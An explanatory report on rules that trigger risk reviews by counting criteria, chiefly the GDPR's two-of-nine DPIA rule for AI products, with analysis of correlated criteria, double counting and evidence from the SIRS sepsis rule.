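# How AI risk review triggers that count criteria behave when criteria overlap and firms adapt

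## What is a criterion-counting trigger, and where is one used for AI?

A risk review is a formal study of the harm a system could do to people, which an organisation carries out before using the system. Reviews take time and expert labour, so regulators do not require one for every system. They need a trigger, which is a rule for deciding which systems must be reviewed.

A criterion-counting trigger consists of a list of n criteria and a cutoff, k. Each criterion is a yes-or-no feature that the rule treats as a sign of risk, such as the use of health data. An organisation counts the criteria that its system meets and must carry out a review if the total is k or more. In symbols, let xᵢ equal 1 if the system meets criterion i and 0 if it does not. The rule requires review when x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ k. Each criterion met adds exactly one to the total, however serious it is and whatever other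 criteria the system meets.

At the lowest cutoff, k = 1, a system goes to review if it meets any one criterion. At the highest, k = n, it must meet every criterion, so a developer can avoid review by changing the system so that it no longer meets one of them. Most counting rules use a cutoff between these extremes. With nine criteria there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of answers. A cutoff of one sends 511 of them to review, a cutoff of two sends 502, and a cutoff of nine sends one. These figures show how strict a rule is on paper, but they don't predict how many reviews it will produce, because real systems are not spread evenly over the patterns.

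A trigger can fail to send a high-risk system to review, which is a missed case, or send a low-risk system, which is a false alarm. The table uses invented figures for 200 systems, 40 of them high-risk, under a cutoff of two.

| | High-risk systems (40) | Low-risk systems (160) |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more criteria: review | 34 correct referrals | 48 false alarms |
| Fewer than two criteria: no review | 6 missed cases | 112 correct passes |

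If the regulator raises the cutoff from two to three, the new rule can only remove systems from review, because every system that meets three criteria also meets two. False alarms might fall from 48 to 16 while missed cases rise from 6 to 15. The right balance depends on how harmful each error is. A false alarm leads to one unneeded assessment, which will usually reveal the mistake, but nobody studies a missed case until something goes wrong.

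### The two-criterion rule in EU data protection law

The clearest counting rule that applies to AI products comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018 and governs the use of personal data whether or not AI is involved. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) where processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. In a DPIA, the organisation describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out measures against the risks. An organisation that skips a mandatory DPIA can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

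"Likely to result in a high risk" is a hard phrase to apply to a particular product. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body made up of Europe's data protection authorities, broke it down into nine criteria. They appear in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), which practitioners know by the reference number WP 248 rev.01. In short form, the criteria are:

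1. evaluation or scoring of people, including profiling and prediction;
2. automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
3. systematic monitoring;
4. sensitive data, or data of a highly personal nature;
5. processing on a large scale;
6. matching or combining datasets;
7. data about vulnerable people, such as children, patients or employees;
8. innovative use of technology, or new technological or organisational solutions;
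9. processing that in itself prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract.

The Article 29 Working Party wrote that "in most cases" an organisation can consider that processing which meets two of these criteria requires a DPIA. It added that the more criteria the processing meets, the more likely it is to be high risk, regardless of the measures the organisation plans to adopt. A promise to encrypt the data therefore does not lower the count. Such measures should be considered in the assessment itself.

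The two-criterion threshold has a basis in the statute. Article 35(3) gives three examples of processing that needs a DPIA, and each combines features that the Working Party later listed as separate criteria. The examples are extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions (criteria 1 and 2), large-scale use of sensitive data (4 and 5), and large-scale systematic monitoring of public areas (3 and 5). These cover roughly three of the 36 possible pairs of the nine criteria, and the two-criterion rule extends a presumption of high risk to the rest.

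The count creates only a presumption. The Working Party gave nine examples, and in eight of them the answer matches the count. Six of those eight need a DPIA, and each meets two to four criteria. For instance, a company that monitors its employees' workstations and internet use meets the criteria of systematic monitoring and vulnerable people. The other two meet one criterion each and need no DPIA. One is an online magazine that mails a generic daily digest to its subscribers, and the other is a shop for vintage car parts that shows adverts based on items viewed on its own site.

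The ninth example, an individual physician who keeps patients' records, breaks the pattern. The physician handles sensitive data about vulnerable people, which meets two criteria, but the Working Party says a DPIA is not likely to be needed. A hospital that processes patients' genetic and health data meets the same two criteria but does need one, because it also operates on a large scale. In a footnote to the first version of the guidelines, from April 2017, the Article 29 Working Party had explained that sensitive data do not automatically present high risks unless an organisation processes them systematically and on a large scale. Its example was a company that asks guests at a corporate event about their food allergies. Yet the employer who monitors staff also meets two criteria and needs a DPIA without any finding on scale. An organisation that only counts criteria therefore cannot distinguish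 the employer's case from the physician's.

The presumption can also fail in the other direction, since the Working Party wrote that an organisation can in some cases consider one criterion enough. None of its nine examples shows such a case, so the organisation has little guidance on which single criterion is serious enough.

### Who does the counting

The organisation counts the criteria itself. The GDPR places the duty on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the personal data. For an AI product, the controller is often the customer, not the developer. A developer may prepare a DPIA on its product and share it for the customer to draw on, but according to the Article 29 Working Party the customer still has to assess its own use.

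An organisation whose processing matches the criteria may still decide against a DPIA if it concludes that high risk is unlikely. It should then justify and document its reasons, and record the views of its data protection officer, who advises it on data protection and monitors its compliance. Where it is unclear whether a DPIA is required, the Working Party recommended doing one.

These duties leave most of the control with the organisation that would have to pay for a review. The guidelines do not require it to send its reasons for not doing a DPIA to an authority for approval. Even a completed DPIA goes to the authority only if the authority asks for it or if high risks remain after the planned measures. The written record matters mainly if an authority later investigates a complaint or an incident and asks why there was no DPIA.

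The count can also change over time. The Working Party said the risk of existing processing could fall if decisions are no longer automated or monitoring is no longer systematic. After such a change, an organisation may find on review that it no longer needs a DPIA. Adopting a new technology or using the data for a new purpose can make a DPIA necessary.

### Counting criteria for a hiring tool

The guidelines contain no example from recruitment, so the following count applies their definitions to an invented product, software that scores job applicants from their CVs. A national retailer uses it on tens of thousands of applications and lets it reject the lowest-scoring half without anyone reading them. At a firm of forty people, the recruiter reads every CV and uses the same software to suggest what order to read them in.

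| Criterion | Retailer | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation or scoring | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Automated decisions | Yes | No, if the recruiter really decides |
| 3. Systematic monitoring | No | No |
| 4. Sensitive data | Arguable: CVs can reveal health or union membership | Arguable |
| 5. Large scale | Yes | No |
| 6. Combining datasets | No, unless the tool adds data from elsewhere | No, on the same condition |
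| 7. Vulnerable people | Arguable: applicants have little power over an employer | Arguable |
| 8. Innovative technology | Arguable | Arguable |
| 9. Bars people from a contract | Yes | Arguable |
| Total | 4 to 7 | 1 to 5 |

The retailer needs a DPIA regardless of how the arguable criteria are interpreted. It would need one even without the count, because its use fits the first example in Article 35(3). The small firm certainly meets one criterion, and four others depend on interpretation. The firm interprets those four itself, and it reaches the cutoff if it decides that any one of them applies.

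Some of the doubt comes from the definitions, which leave several of the answers to judgement. The Working Party named employees as vulnerable but not job applicants, though it also included any case where there is an imbalance between the person and the organisation. It defined "innovative" by the achieved state of technological knowledge, so a criterion that clearly covered CV-scoring software in 2017 may cover it less clearly now. It set no number for "large scale" but listed factors to consider, including the number of people, the volume of data, the duration and the geographical extent.

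### National lists and the 2025–2026 reforms

The count is used alongside official lists. Article 35(4) of the GDPR requires each national data protection authority to publish a list of the kinds of processing that need a DPIA. The Working Party offered its nine criteria to help authorities draw up these lists. It also suggested that authorities might consider listing any processing of biometric data, such as fingerprints or face scans, or of children's data.

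An authority must submit its list to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common European check if the list covers services offered in several member states or could affect the flow of data between them. The EDPB brings the national authorities together and replaced the Working Party in 2018. In its September 2018 opinions on the first draft lists, it held the authorities to the two-criterion standard. It said that biometric data alone did not necessarily signal a high risk, and it asked authorities that had treated such data as sufficient to require at least one further criterion. It asked the same for genetic data and location data, so each of these counted as one of the two criteria needed for a review instead of triggering one by itself.

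The lists still differ between countries, and the European Commission has proposed to replace them. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law presented in November 2025, would create one EU list of processing that needs a DPIA and another of processing that does not. The EDPB would draft both lists, and a common template and method for DPIAs, within nine months after the new law starts to apply. The Commission would review the drafts and could adopt them as binding rules, and both bodies would revisit them at least every three years. National lists would stay valid until the Commission adopted the EU lists. EDRi's *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026) shows the proposal alongside the current law.

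Few of those involved object to a common list. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, called the common lists and templates "positive" in their joint opinion, according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* announcement. The dispute is over who should have final authority over the lists. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, supports consistent criteria but opposes giving the Commission the power to adopt the lists because, it argues, this would politicise technical risk assessments.

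Another part of the proposal would make the high-risk judgement matter more. Organisations whose activity is not data-intensive would no longer have to give people certain information that they can be expected to have already. The exemption would not apply to processing likely to result in a high risk under Article 35. Such an organisation could then avoid both the DPIA and the duty to provide this information by judging that its processing is not likely to be high-risk.

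None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations on a final text can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own position. On 17 November, Turki still described the GDPR changes as planned in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a series on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The national lists therefore remain in force at the start of December 2026, and WP 248 rev.01 remains the common European guidance.

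The EDPB's latest work also keeps the nine criteria. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), a form on which organisations can record an assessment, lists them as tick boxes among the possible reasons for doing a DPIA, alongside the three examples from Article 35(3), national law and the advice of the data protection officer. The accompanying *Explainer* (2026) notes that an organisation may tick more than one box. The form has no space for a total and no cutoff, because an organisation fills it in after deciding to carry out a DPIA. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) states that using the template is voluntary. A public consultation on it ran until 9 June 2026, and Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* reported afterwards that the Board was reviewing the comments before adopting a final version.

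A single EU list would probably not end criterion counting. Article 35(3) and the lists cover kinds of processing that regulators already recognise, so organisations need another test for unlisted products, which will often include new AI products.

### Other rules that count, and rules that do not

The triggers most similar to the two-criterion rule are in national lists that incorporate it. The UK Information Commissioner's Office's list, drawn up under the same regulation, requires a DPIA for innovative technology, including AI, when the processing also meets any other criterion from the European guidelines. AI already counts as one criterion, so meeting any one of the others is enough to require a DPIA.

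Few of the best-known rules written for AI simply count equally weighted criteria. Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it falls within one of the listed uses, subject to exemptions. The Canadian federal government scores automated decision systems with a questionnaire whose answers carry different numbers of points. Several laws on the most capable models start from the amount of computation used in training. The examples of criterion-counting triggers that apply to AI are mainly in data protection law.

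### The case for counting

The Working Party said it set out criteria to ensure a consistent interpretation of when a DPIA is mandatory, and to give legal certainty to the organisations that must decide. EDRi, which is critical of most of the Digital Omnibus, also says consistent criteria can both improve legal certainty and strengthen protection for the people whose data are at stake.

A simple rule also suits the timing of a DPIA. An organisation must carry out the DPIA before the processing begins, and the Working Party advised starting as early in the design as practicable, even while some operations are still unknown. A trigger that depended on complaints, error rates or records of harm would come too late, because none exist at that stage. The organisation can answer the nine questions using only a description of what the product will do, which it has from the start.

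The count is also easy to do and to check. A manager at the forty-person firm can go through the nine questions in an afternoon without a statistician or a lawyer. She does not have to decide whether sensitive data are twice as serious as large scale, or defend a formula. A data protection officer, a works council or a regulator who disagrees with the result can point to the criterion that the firm got wrong, which is harder to do with an overall impression that a product seemed safe. Two firms with the same product and the same facts should reach the same total, and each can foresee the result before it spends money on development.

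A low cutoff makes sense if an unnecessary assessment takes little work, and the GDPR keeps that work down. One DPIA can cover a set of similar operations. In the Working Party's example, a railway operator assesses the cameras in all its stations together. The effort can also vary with the organisation's size, so even a small one can design an assessment to suit its processing.

These arguments show that a count is easy to use, but not that it picks out the right systems. To argue that it does, defenders rely on the Working Party's premise that processing which meets more criteria is more likely to be high-risk. The premise is plausible, and the nine examples mostly fit it. But the Working Party chose those examples itself, and it gave no figures on how often processing turns out to be high-risk when it meets one criterion or when it meets two.

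## What happens to a count when the criteria are correlated?

The Working Party assumed that each further criterion a system meets makes high risk more likely. How much more likely depends on whether that criterion adds new information. Two criteria are correlated when the same systems tend to meet both. The correlation coefficient, r, measures the strength of that tendency. It is 0 when knowing whether a system meets one criterion doesn't help predict whether it meets the other, and 1 when exactly the same systems meet both. It is negative when systems that meet one tend not to meet the other.

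### The same average, a wider spread

Suppose each of nine criteria is met by 10% of systems. The average system then meets 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 criteria, whatever the correlations, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The counts for 100 systems add up to 90, and correlation changes only how that total is distributed among them.

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For one yes-or-no criterion that a share p of systems meet, the variance is p(1 − p), here 0.09. The variance of a total adds up the variances of the n criteria and then adds a term for every pair, counted in both orders. There are n(n − 1) such terms, and each equals r times p(1 − p). This gives:

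variance of the count = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

If the correlation differs from pair to pair, r is the average over all pairs. Nine independent criteria (r = 0) give a variance of 0.81. Nine copies of one criterion (r = 1) give 7.29, nine times as much. In an intermediate case, the criteria form three independent blocks of three identical criteria. Each criterion has a correlation of 1 with two of the other eight and 0 with the remaining six, so r is 0.25 and the variance is 2.43.

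A wider spread means more systems have no ticks and more have high totals. The table gives the share of systems that each cutoff sends to review.

| | Nine independent criteria | Three blocks of three | Nine copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average count | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Variance | 0.81 | 2.43 | 7.29 |
| Cutoff of one | 61.3% | 27.1% | 10% |
| Cutoff of two | 22.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| Cutoff of three | 5.3% | 27.1% | 10% |
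| Cutoff of four | 0.8% | 2.8% | 10% |

Correlation between criteria reduces the number of reviews when one tick is enough to trigger a review, because extra ticks go to systems that already have one. It increases the number when four ticks are required, because hardly any system would meet four unrelated criteria by chance.

At a cutoff of two, correlation can raise or lower the number of reviews. When the criteria are independent, about 39 systems in every hundred meet exactly one, and their ticks lead to no review. In the blocks, no system gets exactly one tick, so more systems reach the cutoff. With nine copies of one criterion, no system gets exactly one tick either, but each reviewed system accounts for nine of the 90 ticks, so only ten systems are reviewed. Small clusters produce the most reviews. If the nine criteria consisted of four identical pairs and one criterion on its own,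 a cutoff of two would send 34.4% of systems to review. A regulator that knows only that its criteria are correlated therefore can't tell whether it will get more or fewer reviews than the independent calculation predicts.

The blocks also change what the cutoff means. A system can score only 0, 3, 6 or 9, so cutoffs of one, two and three all select the same systems, those that meet at least one block. A "two of nine" rule therefore works as "one of three". A regulator that raised the cutoff from two to three to reduce false alarms would still review the same systems. Raising it again to four would eliminate about nine tenths of the reviews. Real criteria are seldom exact copies, so the drops are less sudden in practice, but strongly overlapping criteria still produce them.

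### Three sources of correlation

The simplest source of correlation is redundancy, where one fact meets two criteria. Under the Article 29 Working Party's definitions, any organisation that keeps patients' records meets both the sensitive data and the vulnerable people criteria.

Criteria can also be correlated because the danger itself produces several signs. For example, a hypothetical welfare agency uses software to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud. Its power over people's income lets it score claimants, combine records from other departments and monitor spending. Agencies with little power over people do fewer of these things. The criteria are therefore correlated across agencies, but each is separate evidence of the danger, as a fever and a cough are separate evidence of an infection.

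Some criteria rarely occur together, so they are negatively correlated. A network of street cameras monitors public places but seldom handles genetic data, while a genetic testing company does the reverse. Either may be dangerous. In an extreme case, each of nine criteria applies to 10% of systems and no system meets more than one. The average count is still 0.9, but 90% of systems meet exactly one criterion and a two-criterion rule sends none of them to review. The average correlation in this case is only −0.11, so a rule can fail to trigger any reviews even when the criteria are, on average, only slightly negatively correlated.

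### Which correlation harms accuracy

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 systems, 100 are high-risk. Each criterion applies to 30% of the high-risk systems and 10% of the others.

| Systems that meet | High-risk | Low-risk | Share that is high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition (all 1,000) | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One criterion | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Two independent criteria | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| One criterion and its exact copy | 30 | 90 | 25% |

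The odds of high risk start at 1 to 9. Meeting the first criterion triples them to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance, and meeting an independent second criterion triples them again to 9 to 9, or 50%. If the second criterion duplicates the first, meeting it leaves the odds at 3 to 9. An organisation that counts two ticks in each case will treat a 25% chance of high risk as if it were 50%.

The two criteria are "independent" here in the sense that they are unrelated among high-risk systems and among low-risk systems. Across all 1,000 systems they still have a small correlation, about 0.03, because both are more common where risk is high. This correlation is harmless because it exists only because both criteria detect risk. A regulator cannot tell from the overall correlation whether it comes from redundancy or from risk, and would have to measure it separately among systems that turned out to be high-risk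 and among those that did not. Redundant criteria stay correlated within both groups.

The copied pair in the table also sends more high-risk systems to review than the independent pair, 30 compared with nine, but this advantage disappears over a full list. With nine criteria that are independent in this sense and a cutoff of two, the rule sends 80 of the 100 high-risk systems to review, along with 203 false alarms. If the nine criteria form three blocks of copies, it sends 66 high-risk systems and 244 false alarms. The rule misses more high-risk systems because each has only three separate chances of being noticed instead of nine.

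Redundancy also leaves the regulator with fewer useful cutoffs. On the independent list, a cutoff of three catches 54 high-risk systems with 48 false alarms. With the blocks, no cutoff falls between one that catches 66 high-risk systems with 244 false alarms and one that catches 22 with 25.

### One fact, three ticks: the credit database

One of the Working Party's nine examples is an institution that creates a national credit rating or fraud database. The guidelines list four criteria for it: scoring, automated decisions with significant effects, processing that prevents people from using a service or contract, and sensitive or highly personal data.

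Three of these criteria largely restate the same fact, that software scores people and the score determines who gets credit. The Working Party's example for the scoring criterion is a financial institution that screens its customers against a credit reference database. Its example for the criterion on denial of a service is a bank that does the same to decide whether to offer them a loan. Its definition of a significant automated decision includes processing that may lead to people's exclusion, and refusing a loan is a form of exclusion.

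The national database would need a DPIA even if the three overlapping criteria counted as one, because its use of financial data meets another. It could also meet the large-scale criterion, which the Working Party did not list for it, because it covers a whole country. The overlap matters more for a small user. A furniture shop that runs an automated credit check on the fifty customers a year who ask to pay in instalments would meet the same three criteria, one more than needed to trigger a DPIA, even before considering how many people the check affects or what data it uses.

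In some industries, the three criteria can apply separately. The shop for vintage car parts scores its visitors without deciding anything important about them. The Working Party also found that an archive of sensitive research data can prevent people from exercising a right, though that example involves no scoring. Automatic speed camera fines are decisions with legal effect, but they don't refuse anyone a service. The criteria become redundant when a product uses a score to refuse people something, as lending and recruitment software often does.

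Extra ticks for automated refusal might be deliberate, since the first example in Article 35(3) singles out a similar combination. But a regulator that wants automated refusal to be enough to trigger a review can say so in the rule. When the extra weight comes from three similar questions, organisations have to work out for themselves that one kind of risk counts three times, and a later change to the wording can unintentionally remove that weight.

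### Double counting in decision analysis

Decision analysts met the same problem when they began to score options against several objectives. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) set out theories and procedures for such choices in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. Goodwin and Wright's textbook chapter *Decisions involving multiple objectives* lists five requirements that Keeney and Raiffa proposed for a set of attributes, the features on which an analyst compares options. The set should be complete but no larger than necessary. Each attribute should be specific enough to assess, and the analyst should be able to judge performance on it without considering the others. No attribute should duplicate another, because double counting may give some objectives undue weight in the final decision.

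The chapter suggests testing for redundancy by deleting an attribute and seeing whether the best choice changes. This test works poorly for a counting rule. If review requires two ticks, deleting one of two duplicate criteria can leave a system with one tick and no review. The test would then classify the duplicate as useful, even though double counting decided the outcome. With three copies and the same cutoff, deleting any one copy can have no effect, but deleting two changes the result.

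The UK government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) offers a better test, because it is based on values instead of outcomes. Its example is a drug company that ranks new compounds by both commercial value and unmet medical need. The two scores are correlated, since a drug for a widespread and serious disease will usually sell well. In the test, the company imagines two compounds that are identical, including in cost and financial return, except that one meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that one, it values medical need separately from commercial value, so scoring both is not double counting.

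The same test can be applied to risk by asking whether a regulator would worry more about one of two systems that differ only in the criterion under test. If two databases record people's religion and only one covers children, most people would worry more about the children's database, so vulnerability adds something to sensitive data there. The comparison can't be made for an ordinary medical practice, because every patient record is both sensitive data and data about a vulnerable person. The same two criteria can therefore be separate in one case and redundant in another. The manual accepts that a judgement about double counting cannot be objective, since it depends on what the organisation values.

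For lists without weights, the manual recommends removing marked mismatches between the number of criteria on a topic and the topic's likely importance. This advice is especially relevant to a count, because the number of criteria on a topic is the only weight the topic has. If three questions concern automated decisions and one concerns children, automated decisions can add up to three points and children only one, even though every criterion is worth one point.

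Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured how far such official weights can differ from actual influence in composite indices, which combine several indicators into one score. They defined an indicator's influence as the share of the variation in the final score that would disappear, on average, if the indicator were held fixed. When the relationship between the indicator and the score is a straight line, this share equals their squared correlation.

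In one example, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. All three indicators have the same variance. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, and neither is correlated with publications. The influence of publications is then 1/(3 + 2 × 0.7), or about 23%, while teaching and administration each have an influence of (1 + 0.7)²/(3 + 2 × 0.7), or about 66%. Teaching therefore has almost three times the influence of publications, even though their weights are equal.

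The same algebra applies to a count of equally common criteria. Suppose three of nine criteria are copies of one another and the other six are independent. Each copy then has a squared correlation of 9/15, or 60%, with the total, and each of the other six has 1/15, or about 7%. Each copy therefore has nine times the influence of an independent criterion.

The differences in published indices are large. An earlier version of the paper, *Ratings and rankings* (2011), reports that the weights in the 2009 Human Development Index, the UN's measure of national progress, ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% for life expectancy and income. The four indicators had an average correlation of 0.74, and fixing any one of them would have removed 77% to 84% of the variation in the index. The paper calls weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". Negative correlation had the opposite effect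 in the Sustainable Society Index. Two of its five components had equal weights, yet fixing one would have removed roughly two thirds of the variation and fixing the other about a tenth.

Changing the weights often could not fix the mismatch. The researchers calculated which weights would give each indicator its declared importance in five of the six indices. In four of the five, at least one weight would have to be negative, so a better result on that indicator would lower the score. Equal weights can still work when the components are correlated to a similar degree. The sixth index, the 2010 version of the Human Development Index, had three equally weighted components, and each accounted for between 84% and 90% of the variation.

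These indices rank countries on continuous scales, whereas a trigger matters only at its cutoff, so the percentages do not carry over to risk review. A simulation of drug assessment is closer because its outcome is a decision. *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (2021) compared four ways of combining criteria when recommending one of two treatments, with and without positive correlation between the criteria. One was the linear model, which adds up weighted scores and of which a count is the simplest kind. Correlation was most likely to change the probability of a recommendation by at least 5% under this model. It affected two models that do not simply add less, though in two of the nine scenarios it hardly mattered under any method.

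### Merging criteria and counting families once

The most direct remedy is to merge overlapping criteria into one. The UK manual suggests this when an analyst cannot assess the criteria separately, if the merged criterion is independent of the rest. A regulator could replace separate criteria for scoring, automated decisions and denial of a service with a single question about whether software decides who gets something important.

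Merging correlated criteria can make them less clear. *A multiple criteria approach for constructing a pandemic impact assessment composite indicator* (2021), which describes a Covid-19 index for Portugal with five criteria, discusses whether correlations between them amount to double or triple counting. It argues that double counting does not justify replacing two criteria with one that has different units and is hard for people to understand. The same objection applies to risk review. A firm can say whether it scores people, but a compound question about the "decisional significance" of its software would bring back the vagueness that the nine criteria were meant to remove.

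Counting by families avoids the compound question. A family is a group of criteria that can record the same fact. The organisation still answers every question, but each family adds at most one to the total, even if the system meets several of its criteria. The next table applies this method to the Working Party's examples. Scoring, automated decisions and denial of a service (criteria 1, 2 and 9) form one family, and sensitive data and vulnerable people (4 and 7) form another. The other four criteria are counted separately.

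| Example | Criteria met | Plain count | Families | DPIA likely to be required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's patient data | 4, 5, 7 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Cameras that read number plates on highways | 3, 8 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Monitoring of employees | 3, 7 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Profiles built from public social media | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| National credit or fraud database | 1, 2, 4, 9 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
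| Archive of sensitive research data | 4, 7, 9 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Individual physician's records | 4, 7 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Online magazine's mailing list | 5 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Adverts for vintage car parts | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

With a cutoff of two, the plain count is wrong only for the physician, who reaches two because patient records count twice. The family count matches all nine answers. This is weak evidence for these particular families, since only one answer needed correcting and it is easy to choose groups that fit nine known answers. But it does suggest that double counting explains the one exception.

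In the invented hiring tool example from the previous section, the retailer certainly meets four criteria. Three are in the same family, so its certain total falls to two when each family counts once, and it still needs a DPIA. For the small firm, the plain count could depend on whether its software bars applicants from a contract, which is arguable. That doesn't affect the family count, because this criterion and scoring both describe the ranking of applicants. To trigger a DPIA under the family count, the firm would need a second kind of fact, such as sensitive data in the CVs or an innovative technology.

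Grouping criteria into families can also exclude pairs that should trigger a review. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, a 2026 paper on rules that place options in categories, describes a rule by its smallest sufficient sets, meaning groups of criteria that are enough together but not if any one is missing. The two-criterion rule has 36 such sets, one for each pair, and the two families remove four of them. One of the four is scoring plus automated decisions, the combination behind the first example in Article 35(3). Another is sensitive data plus vulnerable people, which would include the database of children's religion. A regulator could restore both pairs by writing them into the rule as exceptions, or by telling organisations to count two criteria as one only when the same fact satisfies both. The second solution is more accurate but requires judging what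 counts as the same fact.

The regulator also needs to reconsider the cutoff after merging any criteria. In the earlier example of three blocks, the plain rule caught 66 of 100 high-risk systems with 244 false alarms. If the regulator counts each block once and keeps the cutoff at two, the rule catches only 22, with 25 false alarms, because meeting the cutoff now takes two facts, when one could be enough before. To avoid the extra missed cases, the regulator must lower the cutoff to one block or find new criteria that record other facts.

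### Overlap as a second chance

Defenders of overlapping criteria can reply that organisations make mistakes on forms. If a manager overlooks the question about scoring, the question about refusing a service may still catch the product. Overlap also means that a developer trying to game the count has to change or redescribe several answers instead of one.

Asking about the same fact in several questions can make an organisation less likely to miss it. Suppose a product automatically refuses people a service, and an organisation has a 70% chance of recognising this in each relevant question. If there are three such questions and mistakes are independent, the organisation will recognise the refusal in at least one of them 97.3% of the time (1 − 0.3³) and in at least two 78.4% of the time.

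Counting the three questions as one family keeps the full benefit of asking them all, because a single "yes" is enough to record the fact. In a plain count, each added question about a fact makes the organisation more likely to notice it, but also increases the number of points it can earn. With families, a regulator can ask about automated refusal in three ways and still give it one point.

An overlapping question is less likely to catch a wrong "no" if the mistakes are related. A firm that wrongly believes its recruiter makes the real decision may, for that reason, answer "no" both to the question on automated decisions and to the question on refusing a contract. More questions also create more chances of a wrong "yes". If each question has an independent 5% chance of one, three questions produce at least one 14.3% of the time. Overlapping questions are therefore most useful when they draw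 on different evidence about the same fact, for example by asking the engineers what the software does and the customer-service staff what happens to people with low scores.

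## What have medical rules that count criteria shown?

Medicine has figures on how risk changes with the number of criteria met, which the Article 29 Working Party did not provide. For decades, doctors have diagnosed some illnesses by checking whether a patient meets at least k of n listed criteria, and hospitals record what happens to patients afterwards. Researchers can therefore count missed cases and false alarms, and check whether risk changes at the cutoff. They have done this for sepsis, which doctors long defined by at least two of four signs. For alcohol use disorder, which is diagnosed when a patient meets at least two of 11 criteria, they have also studied whether some criteria matter more than others.

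### The sepsis rule: two of four signs

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues and organs. No single test can confirm it. In 1991 a conference of specialists defined it as an infection together with at least two of four signs, which they called the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS):

- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C;
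- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute;
- a breathing rate above 20 breaths a minute, or a low level of carbon dioxide in the blood;
- a white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre, or more than 10% immature cells.

Sepsis with organ failure was called severe sepsis. Kaukonen and colleagues (2015), in *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria in defining severe sepsis*, tested the two-sign rule on records from 172 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand between 2000 and 2013. They identified all 109,663 patients who had both an infection and organ failure before counting signs, so they could see whom the rule left out. It excluded 13,278 patients, about one in eight, who had fewer than two signs. Many of these patients still died, though at a lower rate than the others. Their death rate fell from 27.7% to 9.3% over the 14 years, while the rate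 among patients with two or more signs fell from 36.1% to 18.3%.

Some patients lack the signs for reasons unrelated to how ill they are. The medical news site MDedge reported that Maija Kaukonen, the study's first author, gave as examples elderly people and people taking drugs that affect the heart rate or the immune system. A drug that slows the heart can remove one of the four signs without making the infection any less dangerous.

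The researchers also looked for a jump in risk at the cutoff, between one sign and two, and found none. After they adjusted for other differences between patients, each additional sign raised the odds of death by 13%. If patients with one sign had a 15% chance of dying, the chance would be 13.5% for patients with no signs, 16.6% for two, 18.4% for three and 20.3% for four.

This result supports the Working Party's premise that risk rises with the number of criteria met, at least for these patients and these signs. It does not support setting the cutoff at two, which a regulator would have to justify by weighing false alarms against missed cases.

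### How well the count separates patients

Even when risk rises with the count, the count may do little to separate patients in danger from the rest. *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria and the prediction of hospital mortality* (Taniguchi, Pires and colleagues, 2017) studied 932 intensive care patients at a private hospital in São Paulo. Of those with two or more signs, 16.9% died in hospital, compared with 8.1% of the others. But this threshold flagged 56% of the patients who survived, as well as 76% of those who died.

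Researchers often summarise such results with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true cases that a test catches against the share of other people it wrongly flags, as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

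The São Paulo figures show how this works for a rule with a single cutoff. If we pair a patient who died with one who survived, the rule flags only the patient who died in 33% of pairs (0.76 × 0.44). It flags both or neither in 53%, and only the survivor in the remaining 13%. The AUC counts all of the first group and half of the second, so it is 0.33 + 0.27 = 0.60.

The Simplified Acute Physiology Score 3 (SAPS 3), a much fuller severity score, had an AUC of 0.81 for the same patients. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair, because SAPS 3 was designed to predict death and the SIRS count was not. The comparison is still informative because SAPS 3 also uses temperature, heart rate and white blood cell count, so its advantage must come from the other information it includes and the way it combines everything.

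The position of the cutoff explains little of the difference, because using the whole count from zero to four raised the AUC only to 0.62. The count was also little help in recognising infection. About 20% of all patients had a suspected infection, compared with 24% of those with two or more signs.

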